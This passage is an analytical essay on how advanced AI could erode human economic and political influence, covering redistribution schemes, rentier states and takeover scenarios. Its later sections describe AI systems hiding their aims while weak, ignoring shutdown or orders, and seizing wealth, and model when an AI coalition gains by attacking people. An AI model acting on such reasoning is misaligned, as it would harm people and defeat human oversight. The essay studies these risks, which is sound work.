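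The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where residents rejected stricter reviews of large developments by 325 votes to 105. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the mayor objected to treating the result as a simple vote on data centres. The proposal would not have affected the multibillion-dollar data centre already planned there. The city council had rezoned 320 acres of farmland for light industry in September 2025 so that it could be built. This is a very small example of the kind of transfer that Kulveit and colleagues expect.

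In 2026, up to 13 November, voters limited data centres in 46 of 47 measures (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). Four more measures were due in December, including two in Clarksville, Arkansas, on up to $55 billion of bonds for a data-centre project.

A local ban can keep land in human use, whatever price a developer offers, until voters or officials lift it. But the developer can still build in another town. If many towns passed similar bans, the remaining sites would become more expensive and their owners would gain.

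## Political power and redistribution when citizens' work is no longer needed

Towns could ban data centres because their governments still answer to voters. Most remedies for a shrinking human share of the economy, such as taxing capital, protecting people's land or paying every citizen an income, also depend on governments. People might therefore keep their influence even after losing their economic leverage, if governments continued to respond to citizens whose work and taxes they no longer needed.

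### Why governments heed their citizens

Wealth buys political influence directly, through campaign donations, lobbying and advertising. If workers and owners each spend 0.1% of their income on politics, and workers receive 60% of all income, workers outspend owners by three to two. If output then grows tenfold while total wages stay the same, owners outspend workers by almost 16 to 1. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to influence laws and public attitudes.

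Citizens also have influence because governments depend on them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly in arguing that this dependence pushed rulers to share power. A government has reason to build schools if it needs skilled workers, and to keep conscripts loyal if it needs them to fight. Autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan invested in education, and both countries became democracies about two generations later.

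AI could shrink the revenue that governments raise from work. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, use a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most a government could collect by taxing labour, as a share of output:

maximum labour tax = labour share / (1 + ε × labour share),

where ε measures how strongly people cut back taxable work when taxes rise. With ε at 0.5, the maximum is 46% of output when labour's share is 60%, but only 9.5% when the share is 10%, and 1% when it is 1%. In the last case, a tax strike by every worker in the country would hardly affect the government.

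Police officers and soldiers can refuse orders, especially orders to attack people like themselves. Surveillance used to require people's cooperation too. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants for a population of 16 million, or one employee or informant for every 60 people, according to *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026). If software could watch one person for $50 a year, watching all 16 million would cost $800 million a year, as much as 20,000 employees paid $40,000 each. Page also cites a study of Chinese government purchases that found local unrest increased demand for facial recognition.

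AI can also help citizens watch their governments. In Brazil, activists built a program called Rosie that searches politicians' expense claims for suspicious items and publishes what it finds. Page describes an experiment with about 3,000 people in which using AI to research political questions made them better at telling true claims from false ones. An ordinary internet search helped about as much, so AI may not add much to what citizens can already find out.

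In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that governments and large companies invest in people because people bring them money or can threaten their power. Suppose it costs $150,000 to educate a child who will later pay $400,000 in extra taxes. If AI takes over the work and the extra taxes fall to $20,000, a government that cared only about revenue would close the school. Parents might still prefer human teachers, but Drago and Laine reply that someone would have to be willing to pay for them.

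A government that no longer needs its citizens' work might still keep their schools open if it needs their votes. The argument that it would neglect its citizens is therefore strongest for autocracies. For democracies, the argument depends on whether elections would still constrain a government that had no other reason to hold them fairly.

### The people who run large organisations

The economist Roger Myerson is more concerned about office workers than taxpayers. His paper *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) divides workers into two groups that became visible during the covid-19 pandemic. "Networkers" could work from home because they receive information, apply their knowledge and send instructions or advice. "Caretakers" had to go out because they look after something in a particular place. Many of the people who guide decisions in companies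 and government departments are networkers. Myerson expects AI to threaten networkers' jobs most, because developers can train it on records of how experts responded to the same kinds of information.

Motors replaced human muscle, but electric communication made people who process information more useful. Large organisations hired many more of them during the twentieth century, and Myerson thinks this growth of an educated middle class may have helped democracy spread. If AI reverses this growth, fewer people would direct larger organisations.

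Replacing officials with AI could reduce human influence because officials, like a company's employees, can obstruct or expose a plan they object to. Suppose a ministry has 10,000 officials, and the minister needs the cooperation of hundreds of them to withhold benefits from a hostile region. If AI did most of the work and the ministry needed only 200 officials, the minister might need the cooperation of only five.

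The historical link between a large educated middle class and democracy is less certain. India became a democracy around 1950, when fewer than one in five of its people could read, so such a middle class is not essential. AI might also spread power instead of concentrating it, by letting a small group do work that used to take a large organisation. Myerson's point about officials' cooperation doesn't depend on either issue, because it concerns what happens inside whichever organisations still hold power.

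Myerson also suggests taxing AI to subsidise education, since people and employers may stop investing in skills. The subsidy could keep people able to understand and challenge decisions, even if it did not get them jobs.

### The comparison with oil-funded states

Rentier states, which get most of their revenue from a resource such as oil, already have little need of their citizens' taxes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who pay no tax take less part in politics, while the government can use its oil money to keep the army and the wealthy loyal. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect, because oil runs out and an oil state still needs people to staff its offices and police, work that AI could eventually do.

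Living standards in rentier states vary widely. Drago and Laine cite research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Throughout that period, each was ruled by an autocrat who had taken power in the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109. Irwin and colleagues are wrong to write that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty.

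Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they fear a revolt. If so, Omanis did well partly because neglecting them risked a revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would protect people in an AI-funded state, since surveillance and cheap armed drones could make a revolt hopeless.

Norway fits the pessimistic account least well. It gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, and when Drago and Laine wrote, its oil fund was worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Yet it is one of the world's most democratic countries. Drago and Laine attribute this to the strong democracy and capable civil service that Norway had before it found oil. They cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those already highly democratic did not.

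A reader's comment on *The Intelligence Curse* correctly objects that Norway and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which the series contrasts, differ in too many ways to show that institutions made the difference. Oman and Equatorial Guinea are a better comparison because their resource incomes were similar, but neither was a democracy, so comparing them cannot show what democracy would have added.

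Norway is a limited test of what happens when a state stops needing its people, because most Norwegian adults work and pay tax, and the government raises about 70% of its revenue from sources other than oil. Oil made the government richer without making workers dispensable. No country has yet combined a secure democracy with an economy that hardly needs its citizens' work.

The richer Gulf monarchies may be the closest existing parallel to relative disempowerment. Their citizens generally live well, with free healthcare and a good chance of a government job, but they cannot vote their rulers out. Similarly, an AI-funded state could treat people generously for decades without giving them any influence over it.

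### Whether support needs a return

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, reply that this view of government may be too fatalistic. Nearly every rich country makes large payments to people whose labour is not considered very valuable, including the destitute, disabled people and especially the elderly. These payments have continued for generations even though cutting them would not reduce output.

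Support for citizens whose work is no longer needed could sustain itself through tax enforcement. If one rich person evades tax, other taxpayers fund the courts and inspectors who pursue the evader. Each taxpayer keeps paying because the others would fund the same action against them. In principle, the owners of an automated economy could enforce taxes on one another this way indefinitely, with the revenue going to everyone else.

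The elderly are a favourable case, however. Most of them worked and paid into the system, they vote in large numbers, and nearly every younger taxpayer expects to grow old. After full automation, a few owners might pay for everyone else without ever expecting to need the money themselves. Payments to the elderly show that people can keep public support after they stop working, but not that a government would support a whole population it didn't need. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that people might want a stronger guarantee than an arrangement among the wealthy.

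Trammell and Patel add that redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts. Governments now limit taxes partly so that people still gain from working hard or starting a business. That reason would disappear if machines did the work. Redistribution should also be easier because most voters consider inherited wealth less deserved than wages.

### How much control each remedy gives

Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals by how much control each gives people over both capital and the income from it. Philanthropy ranks lowest because it gives people no control, and Trammell and Ho say nobody proposes to rely on it.

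Three of the other proposals could pay the same amount but with very different security. In a hypothetical country with a million adults, AI capital is worth $1 trillion and earns 10% a year. The government could tax 30% of those earnings and give each adult a basic income of $30,000 a year. It could instead own 30% of the capital through an investment fund and pay each adult the same amount in dividends, or give each adult $300,000 of shares to own personally, which would also earn $30,000 a year.

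| Remedy | What it secures | Who could revoke it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | An income, for as long as the tax comes in | Any later legislature | Companies leave, or voters lose control of the government |
| State investment fund | Dividends, and shareholder votes cast by the state | Whoever controls the government | Politicians raid the fund or misuse its votes |
| Capital owned by each citizen | Dividends and votes in people's own hands | A government willing to expropriate everyone | People sell their shares, or are too scattered to use their votes |
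| Citizens' capital with a physical switch | The ability to stop machines | Anyone able to disable the switches | Accidents, sabotage, or new machines without switches |

Basic income is the simplest form of redistribution to start and to stop. Kulveit and colleagues warn that it could also make citizens dependent on the state's goodwill, reversing the relationship in which the state needs taxpayers' cooperation to fund itself. The government could then threaten to stop paying people who protest. A constitutional rule that everyone receives the same amount would make that harder, but only while courts could enforce it.

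A state fund gives the government a shareholder's rights in addition to its power to tax, and it still collects dividends if a company moves. Citizens own the money collectively but depend on politicians to pay it out. Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from an oil-financed fund since 1982. In 2016 its governor left the fund intact but vetoed about half of that year's payment, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto.

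Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a much larger fund. Under his bill, the largest AI companies would pay a single tax by handing half of their shares to a sovereign wealth fund (PYMNTS, *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*, 2026). If the shares carried ordinary votes, whoever controlled the US government would very nearly control those companies too. That could give voters far more influence than a basic income would, or give extraordinary power to a government that ignored them.

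Shares that citizens own personally are harder to take away, since the government would have to expropriate every voter at once. But in the example each adult would hold 0.00003% of the capital, and most small shareholders don't vote. A well-run fund that voted 30% of the shares on citizens' behalf might therefore give them more say than a million separate holdings. Trammell and Ho suggest that companies could give small shareholders a veto over certain changes. The government might also have to restrict sales, because people who needed money could otherwise sell their stake permanently.

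People could also buy shares with a basic income, so it is not obvious that the government should choose for them. Trammell and Ho give three possible reasons why it should: many people might save too little or invest badly, large funds can invest more cheaply, and widespread ownership protects everyone, including people who would rather have had the cash, from a few very powerful owners.

A fund's share of capital shrinks if it reinvests a smaller part of its dividends than other owners do. If the fund in the example pays out all its dividends while other owners reinvest half of theirs, the others' capital grows 5% a year and the fund's doesn't grow at all. The fund's share of the capital falls from 30% to 14% after 20 years and below 4% after 50. A 30% tax would still collect 30% of all capital income. To keep its share, the fund would also have to reinvest half of its dividends, which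 would cut the first year's payment to $15,000. The same applies to people who live on their own shares.

The most direct form of control is physical. Trammell and Ho describe giving each citizen some valuable equipment with a device that lets them direct it, shut it down or even destroy it. Citizens could then withhold their machines' work, as workers now withhold their own in a strike. Trammell and Ho use the idea mainly to show how far control could go, and they note the immense risks of building a way to destroy critical infrastructure.

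According to Trammell and Patel, people can have power because production depends on them, as it does on workers today, or because they can cause enough destruction that others have to listen. AI might give more people the second kind of power even as it removes the first. A society might then have to deliberately create the bargaining power that people used to get from their jobs, just as people who no longer do physical work go to the gym to stay fit.

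But the switches would probably become less effective over time. Companies would have a strong incentive to build new machines without them, so machines with switches would make up a shrinking share of the economy. A government could require switches on all new equipment, but then people would depend on the government again.

### Taxing capital

Basic income and schemes that buy capital for citizens both need continuing revenue. Trammell and Patel favour a global, progressive tax on capital. A flat tax with the revenue shared equally would reduce income differences but still let ownership concentrate. Trammell and Patel would tax large inheritances especially heavily. This should discourage saving less than other taxes on capital would, because people tend to care less about what they leave behind than about what they will spend themselves.

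Albrecht objects in his newsletter, Economic Forces, that workers would end up paying such a tax as long as their labour still matters. If savers want 5% after tax and the government takes 20% of capital income, investments must earn 6.25% before tax. Those that earn less will not go ahead, leaving workers with fewer machines.

The effect can reduce wages by more than the tax raises for workers. Suppose output is 100, workers receive 60, and the elasticity of substitution is one. If savers require a 5% return after tax, the 20% tax eventually shrinks the capital stock by 31% and output by 14%. Wages fall to 51.7. The tax raises 6.9, so even if workers receive all of it, their total income is 58.6, down from 60.

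This result assumes that savers will never accept a lower return. Some would, and existing factories do not vanish when a tax rises, so the loss would probably be smaller and take years to appear. A worldwide tax would stop owners from moving capital to another country, but it would not remove the problem, because they could still spend their money instead of investing it.

The objection that taxing capital income lowers wages weakens as machines become able to do everything. Wages then no longer depend on how much capital there is, so the tax can't lower them in the same way. The tax would still slow growth. If capital earns 10% a year and owners save half of their after-tax income, a 20% tax reduces growth from 5% to 4% a year. After 50 years, output would be 38% lower than without the tax, but people without capital would receive a fifth of all capital income instead of none.

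### Competition for mobile capital

A country that raises its tax on capital when others don't could lose new investment to them. Trammell and Patel imagine two countries with equal amounts of capital, one of which raises its tax. Investors leave their existing machines in place but put all new investment in the other country. If capital earns 5% a year and its owners reinvest everything, the low-tax country has twice as much capital as the other after about eight years. At a return of 20%, this takes just over two years, and at 100%, about seven months.

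Automation would also give investors more choice about where to locate production. Most factories now need skilled workers nearby, which limits how much production a small tax haven can attract. Robots would remove that limit, and companies might even operate in international waters or in space. Today, other countries can punish a tax haven without much harm to themselves. But if one country attracted most of the world's machines, it could become too strong for the others to punish. Drago and Laine similarly argue that a country that taxed its AI companies to support its citizens could fall behind its rivals.

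Recent attempts at coordination have had mixed results. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum corporate tax of 15%, but in 2025 the G7 agreed to exempt US multinationals from its main rules, and most of the leading AI companies are American. Trammell and Patel have what they call a tenuous hope that AI could help governments detect evasion and make credible commitments to one another.

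Land cannot move, but Trammell and Patel note that a tax on natural resources can raise no more than the resources earn, which is currently a small part of income. Data centres are also hard to move once built. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on their property, electricity and sales among options for local, state and federal governments. These taxes would work best where companies have few other suitable sites. A state fund's dividends would be safe even if companies relocated, which is a strong practical argument for ownership over taxation.

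### Taxing the use of AI

Irwin and colleagues propose taxing AI in the country where people use it. AI companies usually charge by the token, a short piece of text that a language model reads or writes, and a token tax would add a percentage to that charge. If someone in Argentina paid for an American model, Argentina would collect the tax, even if the data centre were in Texas. Poorer countries without their own AI companies would therefore get some revenue.

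The cloud companies that run the models would check the number of tokens. If they could not verify the number from outside, the government would charge a standard amount for that kind of model, as Norway has done for oil companies that might understate their income. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model itself. Irwin and colleagues say the first two methods still need research. They also have no ready solution for a company that runs a freely available model on its own computers, though they suggest an international register of advanced chips.

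The tax would apply only to final consumption. A person who pays for a chatbot would owe it, but an insurance company that replaces its claims staff with AI would not. Irwin and colleagues want this exemption so that the tax doesn't discourage investment, and the exemption would also weaken Albrecht's objection. But it excludes most of the work that AI takes over from employees, and therefore most of the potential revenue. If consumers spent $100 billion a year directly on AI, a 10% tax would raise $10 billion, compared with the roughly $7 trillion the US government spends annually.

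Falling prices would reduce the revenue further. Irwin and colleagues argue that a tax on tokens is steadier than one on computation, because a more efficient model uses less computation to write the same text. However, revenue from a percentage tax falls with the price. If tokens that cost $1 last year cost 50 cents now, a 10% tax raises 5 cents instead of 10, and people must use twice as many tokens for revenue to stay the same.

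Countries that host the AI companies might also block the tax. The United States threatened tariffs against European countries that taxed the revenue of American technology companies. Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups of countries act together, as the European Union did with its privacy law and AI Act.

A bill proposed by US lawmakers would tax AI tokens and, if AI causes mass unemployment, spend the revenue on jobs in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). People in those jobs would have wages and useful work, but less leverage than workers whom employers need for profit, because the jobs would last only as long as politicians chose to fund them.

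### Whether votes are enough

Voting could preserve human influence after work has lost its value, as it already does on a small scale for retired people. For it to work for everyone, elections would have to remove governments that ignored voters, the police and army (or the machines that replaced them) would have to obey the winner, and officials would have to understand enough to make AI systems carry out what voters chose.

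Officials could lose that understanding without anyone attacking democracy. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes governments that keep elections and formal authority while AI systems make the real decisions. These governments devote their money and best staff to visible crises, hand more work to AI to save time, and lose the experts who could have challenged it. In Sahoo's simulations, people's ability to govern declines past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 with safeguards such as a formal way to contest decisions. These time estimates follow from numbers Sahoo chose, so they are not evidence of how long the decline would take. The mechanism is still plausible, and it matches what happens in companies whose staff stop practising the work they supervise.

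Sahoo proposes protected budgets for long-term planning and a requirement that people deliberate on the most important decisions, even where AI would be faster. Voters would have to accept slower and more expensive government before the experts had left.

Citizens also have more bargaining power while their work is still needed. Workers can strike, governments rely largely on taxes on wages, and armies consist of people. A government that refused to share the gains from AI today would face opposition from people it still needs. Once it no longer needed them, they would have to rely on whatever rights they had already secured. Irwin and colleagues therefore argue for passing a token tax early.

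Albrecht's objection is a reason to wait, since a heavy tax on capital could lower wages while most people still live on them. A government could address both concerns by creating the institutions early and increasing the amounts later. For example, it could buy 1% of the shares of large AI companies each year, which would give citizens a fifth of them after 20 years. It could also pass a capital tax that starts very low and rises automatically as labour's share of income falls. A later legislature could repeal the tax or sell the shares, but that would take money from voters who had already begun to receive it.

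## Whether the outcome depends on conflict

Votes, taxes and property rights protect people only while the most powerful parties respect them. If AI systems, or the people who control them, became far stronger than everyone else, they might keep obeying the law or they might break it. They might also break it earlier, while others could still stop them.

Human influence could disappear in three ways. In peaceful replacement, firms use AI instead of people, and everyone keeps their property, which becomes a tiny part of a much larger economy. In replacement followed by expropriation, the same happens, but the AI systems or their controllers later take what people have left. In an early seizure, AI systems take power by force while people still do most of the work and own nearly everything.

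Wages, profits and ownership would change in the same way during a peaceful replacement as in the years before an expropriation, so economic statistics can't show which is under way.

### From sudden takeover to slow failure

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) offers an alternative to the familiar picture of a malicious AI that surprises its creators. It starts from the gap between what is easy to measure and what people want. It's easier to raise someone's reported satisfaction than to improve their life, and easier to increase their wealth on paper than their control over resources. Christiano argues that AI trained by trial and error would widen this gap. Companies would learn to raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors would still own shares, but their advisers would persuade them that they were changing the world when they weren't.

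People would grow richer for a while, and there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong. Countries that tried to slow this process would fall behind. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". It doesn't require a battle, though the companies eventually turn to extortion and theft.

In the essay's other half, which ends "with a bang", training might produce some AI systems that try to expand their own influence. While they are weak, their best strategy is to be useful and look harmless. That changes once so much depends on automation that people couldn't recover if many systems failed together. A war or a cyberattack could then set off a chain of failures that leaves people unable to remove the influence-seeking systems. Christiano also describes a bloodless version, in which military leaders give an order and their automated forces ignore it.

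In the comments, Carl Shulman objected that readers would conclude that no robot army ever takes control. Christiano agreed that AI systems would end up with military power, perhaps about a year after things went wrong, but considered the earlier loss of control the decisive moment. Shulman thought a half-lost position would not last, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to repair the damage and people without it would go on to lose nearly everything. Both accounts imply that the peaceful stage would be short.

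In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) describes a longer peaceful stage. In the main story, companies adopt software that does most of a manager's job, and those that refuse fall behind. The automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another in materials, construction and energy, and form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. They give the workers they replace very generous retirement packages and sell people many cheap goods. Because prices are low, nobody can make a legal case that the companies cause harm. Their own boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them.

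By the time people are sure, the companies are well defended and people's basic needs depend on them. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen, and people die out. No one declares war, but the ending is hardly peaceful, since the companies destroy what people need to live and defend themselves against anyone who tries to stop them.

Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that keep up instead of falling behind, and the ending stays the same. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, where the others keep going if one person wanders off and it hardly matters who is in front. Competition to produce more keeps the economy on course in the same way, so correcting or shutting down one company wouldn't change where the others were heading. The comparison explains well why automation might continue whoever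 leads it, but it explains much less about why companies would go on to consume the oxygen, which depends on what they are trying to achieve.

### Takeover as a branch in a tree

The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, arrange such scenarios in a tree. The title refers to the probability that AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment, which they calculate as

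p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Here p₁ is the probability that AI becomes better than people at every economically valuable task, and p₂ is the probability that such AI then takes over. The third term, p₃, is the probability that its goals conflict with human flourishing if it does take over. The last term, p₄, is the probability that an AI with good goals can't correct them when circumstances change.

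A takeover in this tree means that AI makes the most important decisions and people can no longer interfere. This may happen because AI pursues its own goals, or because people voluntarily hand over decisions to cut costs and keep up with competitors. The tree has no separate branch for violence. Growiec and Prettner mention gradual disempowerment by name only later, listing it with pollution and the loss of purpose as a side effect of rapid growth under AI rule.

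They offer several sets of probabilities purely as illustrations. Three of them show how much depends on what counts as a bad outcome.

| Assumptions | AI takes over | p(doom) | AI takes over and people flourish |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four probabilities are 50% | 25% | 19% | 6% |
| AI is certain to arrive but probably won't take over | 30% | 20% | 11% |
| AI is certain to arrive, will probably take over, and is probably well aligned | 80% | 15% | 65% |

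The last row has the lowest p(doom) and by far the highest chance that people lose control. Growiec and Prettner call a takeover by well-aligned AI that can correct its goals "cornucopia" and treat it as the best case. People would be extremely rich and the AI would adjust to what it learned about their needs, but they could not overrule it. Someone who values human influence for its own sake would put the risk in that row at 80% rather than 15%.

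Growiec and Prettner also argue that explosive growth requires a takeover, because slow human decisions would hold everything else back. That conclusion follows if people have to approve each decision. It is much less clear if people set the goals and review the results once a year, since companies could run at full speed in between. These reviews preserve human influence only if people can still enforce a change of course, which depends on whether AI systems would accept one.

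### When an attack would pay

A simple model shows when AI systems would gain by taking everything. People hold a share s of all wealth, and a coalition of AI systems holds the rest. The coalition could attack, with a chance p of winning. The fighting would destroy a fraction d of all wealth, the winner would take what was left and the loser would get nothing. On average, an attack pays the coalition when

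p × (1 − d) > 1 − s.

The left side is what it can expect from attacking, and the right side is what it already has.

| Human share | Chance that AI wins | Wealth destroyed | AI's expected share if it attacks | AI's share in peace | Does an attack pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 20% | 72% | 50% | Yes |
| 5% | 90% | 20% | 72% | 95% | No |
| 5% | 99% | 3% | 96% | 95% | Yes, barely |

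A coalition with a 90% chance of winning would attack people who held half of all wealth but not people who held 5%, because it would be risking its own 95% to gain the last 5%. A shrinking human share therefore gives people some protection, since there is less to take from them. But people who have lost their economic role would probably also be weaker. If that raises the coalition's chance of winning to 99% and cuts the share of wealth destroyed in the fight to 3%, the coalition would again expect to gain by attacking.

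People are safe from attack as long as they hold less than 28% of wealth in the first case, or less than about 4% in the weaker position. Whether replacement stays peaceful depends on which falls faster, people's share of wealth or their ability to make an attack costly.

People might also attack. Their chance of winning is 1 − p, so they gain on average when (1 − p) × (1 − d) is greater than s. With a 10% chance of winning and 20% destruction, they can expect to end up with 8% of the original wealth. People who hold 5% would then do better by attacking, even though the AI coalition has no reason to start a fight. Neither side gains from attacking if people hold between 8% and 28%. The width of that range always equals d, the share of wealth that a war would destroy, so the range is narrow when a war would destroy little.

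Peace could also break down because the range of peaceful divisions changes over time. Suppose people hold 20% of the wealth, which is safe for now, but everyone expects them to weaken until holding more than 4% would invite an attack. If they fight now, they can expect to end up with 8%. If they wait, they will have to give up most of their wealth or lose it. People who cared only about the long run would do better to fight early, even though a peaceful division exists at every moment.

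AI systems could gain on average from seizing wealth by force early, even if they would probably fail. If they hold 1% of wealth and have a 10% chance of winning a conflict that destroys a fifth of all wealth, their expected share after attacking is 8% of the current total. They have little to lose, unless they expect to become much richer by waiting. With the 5-point lead in growth from the earlier compounding example, they would hold half of all wealth after 92 years without fighting. A patient AI system would prefer that to a 90% chance of losing everything. So in this model, expecting to take over peacefully could help deter AI systems from attacking.

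The model greatly simplifies by treating all AI systems as a single party. To act together, thousands of systems working for rival companies would have to find one another, agree on a division and trust that none of them would report the plan. A commenter on Christiano's essay argued that the systems with the most influence have the most to lose from a catastrophe and so have reason to police the others. Another replied that AI systems might strike anyway if they expected people to take their influence back.

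### Whether shared law would protect people

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people should worry less about what future robots want and more about whether robots and people live under the same law. He compares this to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they need the locals to respect their property, whatever else the locals like. If robots settle their own disputes under the same law that protects people, they would put their own property at risk by breaking it.

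*The case for AI property rights* applies this to AI systems that don't share human goals. An AI system without legal standing has nothing to lose from a revolt, whereas one that owns assets would, by revolting, endanger the arrangement that let it acquire them. Even a system that wanted only paperclips could work, invest and buy paperclips. The essay accepts that AI systems with some goals would rebel no matter what rights they had.

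However, a strong group can take a weak group's property and still uphold the law among its own members. In 1972 Uganda's ruler, Idi Amin, expelled most of the country's Asian minority and gave their businesses to others. Many of the businesses then failed because the people who knew how to run them had gone. The expropriation happened even though losing those skills damaged Uganda's economy. If AI systems took property from people who no longer did any essential work, there would be no comparable loss of skills. People and machines are also easy to tell apart, so AI systems could keep enforcing contracts with one another after they had stopped honouring those with people.

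Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, give the most detailed account of how law could make peace more advantageous than conflict. They start from present law, under which an AI system is its owner's property. A company has good reason to shut down or retrain a system whose goals differ from its own, and a capable system has reason to resist. In their example, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Attacking is better for each side whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if neither had.

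Salib and Goldstein argue that a promise not to shut AI systems down wouldn't solve this problem, because people might break it as the systems became more capable. They think trade would work better, so they want AI systems to be able to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. An AI system could then supply a cancer treatment in return for computing capacity, and both sides would gain from each deal and expect to gain from the next.

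Suppose expected trade raises the value of peace from 3,000 to 10,000 for each side, and the other figures stay the same. Attacking a peaceful partner then means giving up 10,000 for 5,000. Peace is still not guaranteed, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. But each side will keep the peace if it thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that the other will. If peace were worth only 6,000, each side would need to see more than a one-in-two chance. Salib and Goldstein see law partly as a way to create that confidence, since passing a law on AI contracts shows that people intend to trade.

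The same approach can be applied to the seizure model. When people hold 5% of wealth and AI has a 99% chance of winning, peace becomes the better choice if trade adds a little over 1% to the AI coalition's wealth. When people hold half and AI has a 90% chance of winning, trade would have to add 44%. Small gains from trade can therefore protect people when they own little, but not when they still own half of all wealth.

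Once labour's share of income in Restrepo's model has fallen below 1%, the AI coalition would lose very little trade by attacking, so people might not keep even that small share. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their proposal does little good once people no longer have a comparative advantage, and that it fails if an AI is so powerful that it could attack with almost no loss or risk. They think people will keep a comparative advantage for longer than many expect, because AI's time may become so valuable that it is worth leaving some jobs, such as maintaining server farms, to people.

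They would also deny AI systems the right to copy themselves, improve themselves without limit or keep their activities private. Secrecy is dangerous because it can lead both sides to think they are stronger, which is often how wars begin. Suppose people and AI systems each believed they had a 60% chance of winning a war that would destroy a tenth of all wealth and leave the rest to the winner. Each would expect to end up with 54% of the original wealth on average, and no peaceful division could give both that much.

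The technology analyst Ben Thompson doubts the premise that property law would last. In *AI and the Human Condition*, a January 2026 Stratechery reply to Trammell and Patel, he finds it odd to imagine AI that has fantastic abilities but remains under human control and follows the property law of 2025. He thinks it more realistic that such an AI would escape human control. He also expects people to change their ideas about property if machines can give everyone whatever they want.

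In terms of the model, Thompson expects p to approach 1 and d to approach 0, in which case AI systems would gain from an attack however little people own. Great ability makes a high p likely but doesn't by itself make d small, because the losing side could wreck some of the property at stake, such as power stations and chip factories. Hanson's argument is therefore reasonable while people can still do serious damage or AI systems still need one another's trust. It is much less reassuring about the distant future, when people would depend on the self-restraint of AI systems that gained little from having them around.

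Even if giving AI systems property rights prevented violence, as Salib and Goldstein intend, it would also make it easier for people to lose influence peacefully. Those rights would let AI systems save and invest on their own account, which is how they could come to own most of the economy.

### If every AI served its owner

Christiano objected to Critch's story on the grounds that no separate AI coalition would exist if every AI system did what its owner wanted. An automated company aligned with its shareholders would compete as hard as any other, but it would spend the proceeds on what the shareholders wanted. If food or oxygen ran short, it would work to secure them. Christiano asked at what point such a company would start to abandon its owners, and why its AI chief executive wouldn't tell the board what was happening.

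Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. A board that regularly checks its automated chief executive makes its company slower than its rivals, so it checks less and less. Every board would prefer that all the companies slow down, but the boards fail to reach an agreement. Small errors could then build up. If each decision preserved 99.99% of what the owners wanted, 99% would remain after 100 decisions but only 37% after 10,000. This assumes that all the errors point the same way and that nobody corrects them.

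Christiano has the stronger argument about extinction, since shareholders would notice a lack of breathable air and their AI systems would try to help. But Critch's argument about influence is stronger, because a board that has stopped checking on its AI has given up control, even if the AI would have obeyed it.

An AI system could also become independent without any technical failure if its owner dies. Matthew Barnett gives the example of an AI system that faithfully serves a billionaire. After the billionaire's death, it might keep pursuing what it predicts the billionaire would have wanted and resist anyone who tried to shut it down.

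Perfectly obedient AI wouldn't prevent violence between people either. Suppose a group of owners holds 70% of all wealth and controls an automated army with a 90% chance of seizing the other 30%, in a war that would destroy a fifth of all wealth. By the same formula, attacking gives them an expected 72% of the original wealth (90% of the remaining 80%), slightly more than the 70% they already hold. An automated army would also have no soldiers who might refuse to fire on their neighbours.

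However, people usually value extra wealth less as they get richer. If an owner has to become four times richer to feel twice as well off, the wealth gained from the attack is no longer worth a 10% chance of losing everything. Most people would also refuse to attack for moral reasons. Alignment would therefore make expropriation less likely if owners had ordinary human desires, but it wouldn't stop an owner who wanted to rule the world.

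### Why people might not stop it

A peaceful loss of influence requires billions of people to let it happen. Jedlička's August 2026 critique argues that gradual scenarios leave out this step. English textile workers in 1811 and farm labourers in 1830 smashed the machines that threatened their livelihoods. AI now also threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising.

Jedlička expects AI to create supporters too. People who work for AI companies or depend on their services would have reason to defend them, while people who had lost jobs or independence might form a movement against them. Because laws and institutions differ between the United States, China and the European Union, the struggle could go differently in each, and several separate paths are more likely than a single worldwide loss of human power. The mere expectation of powerful AI could provoke enough resistance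 to change how companies develop it. Data centres already met some resistance in the local votes of November 2026.

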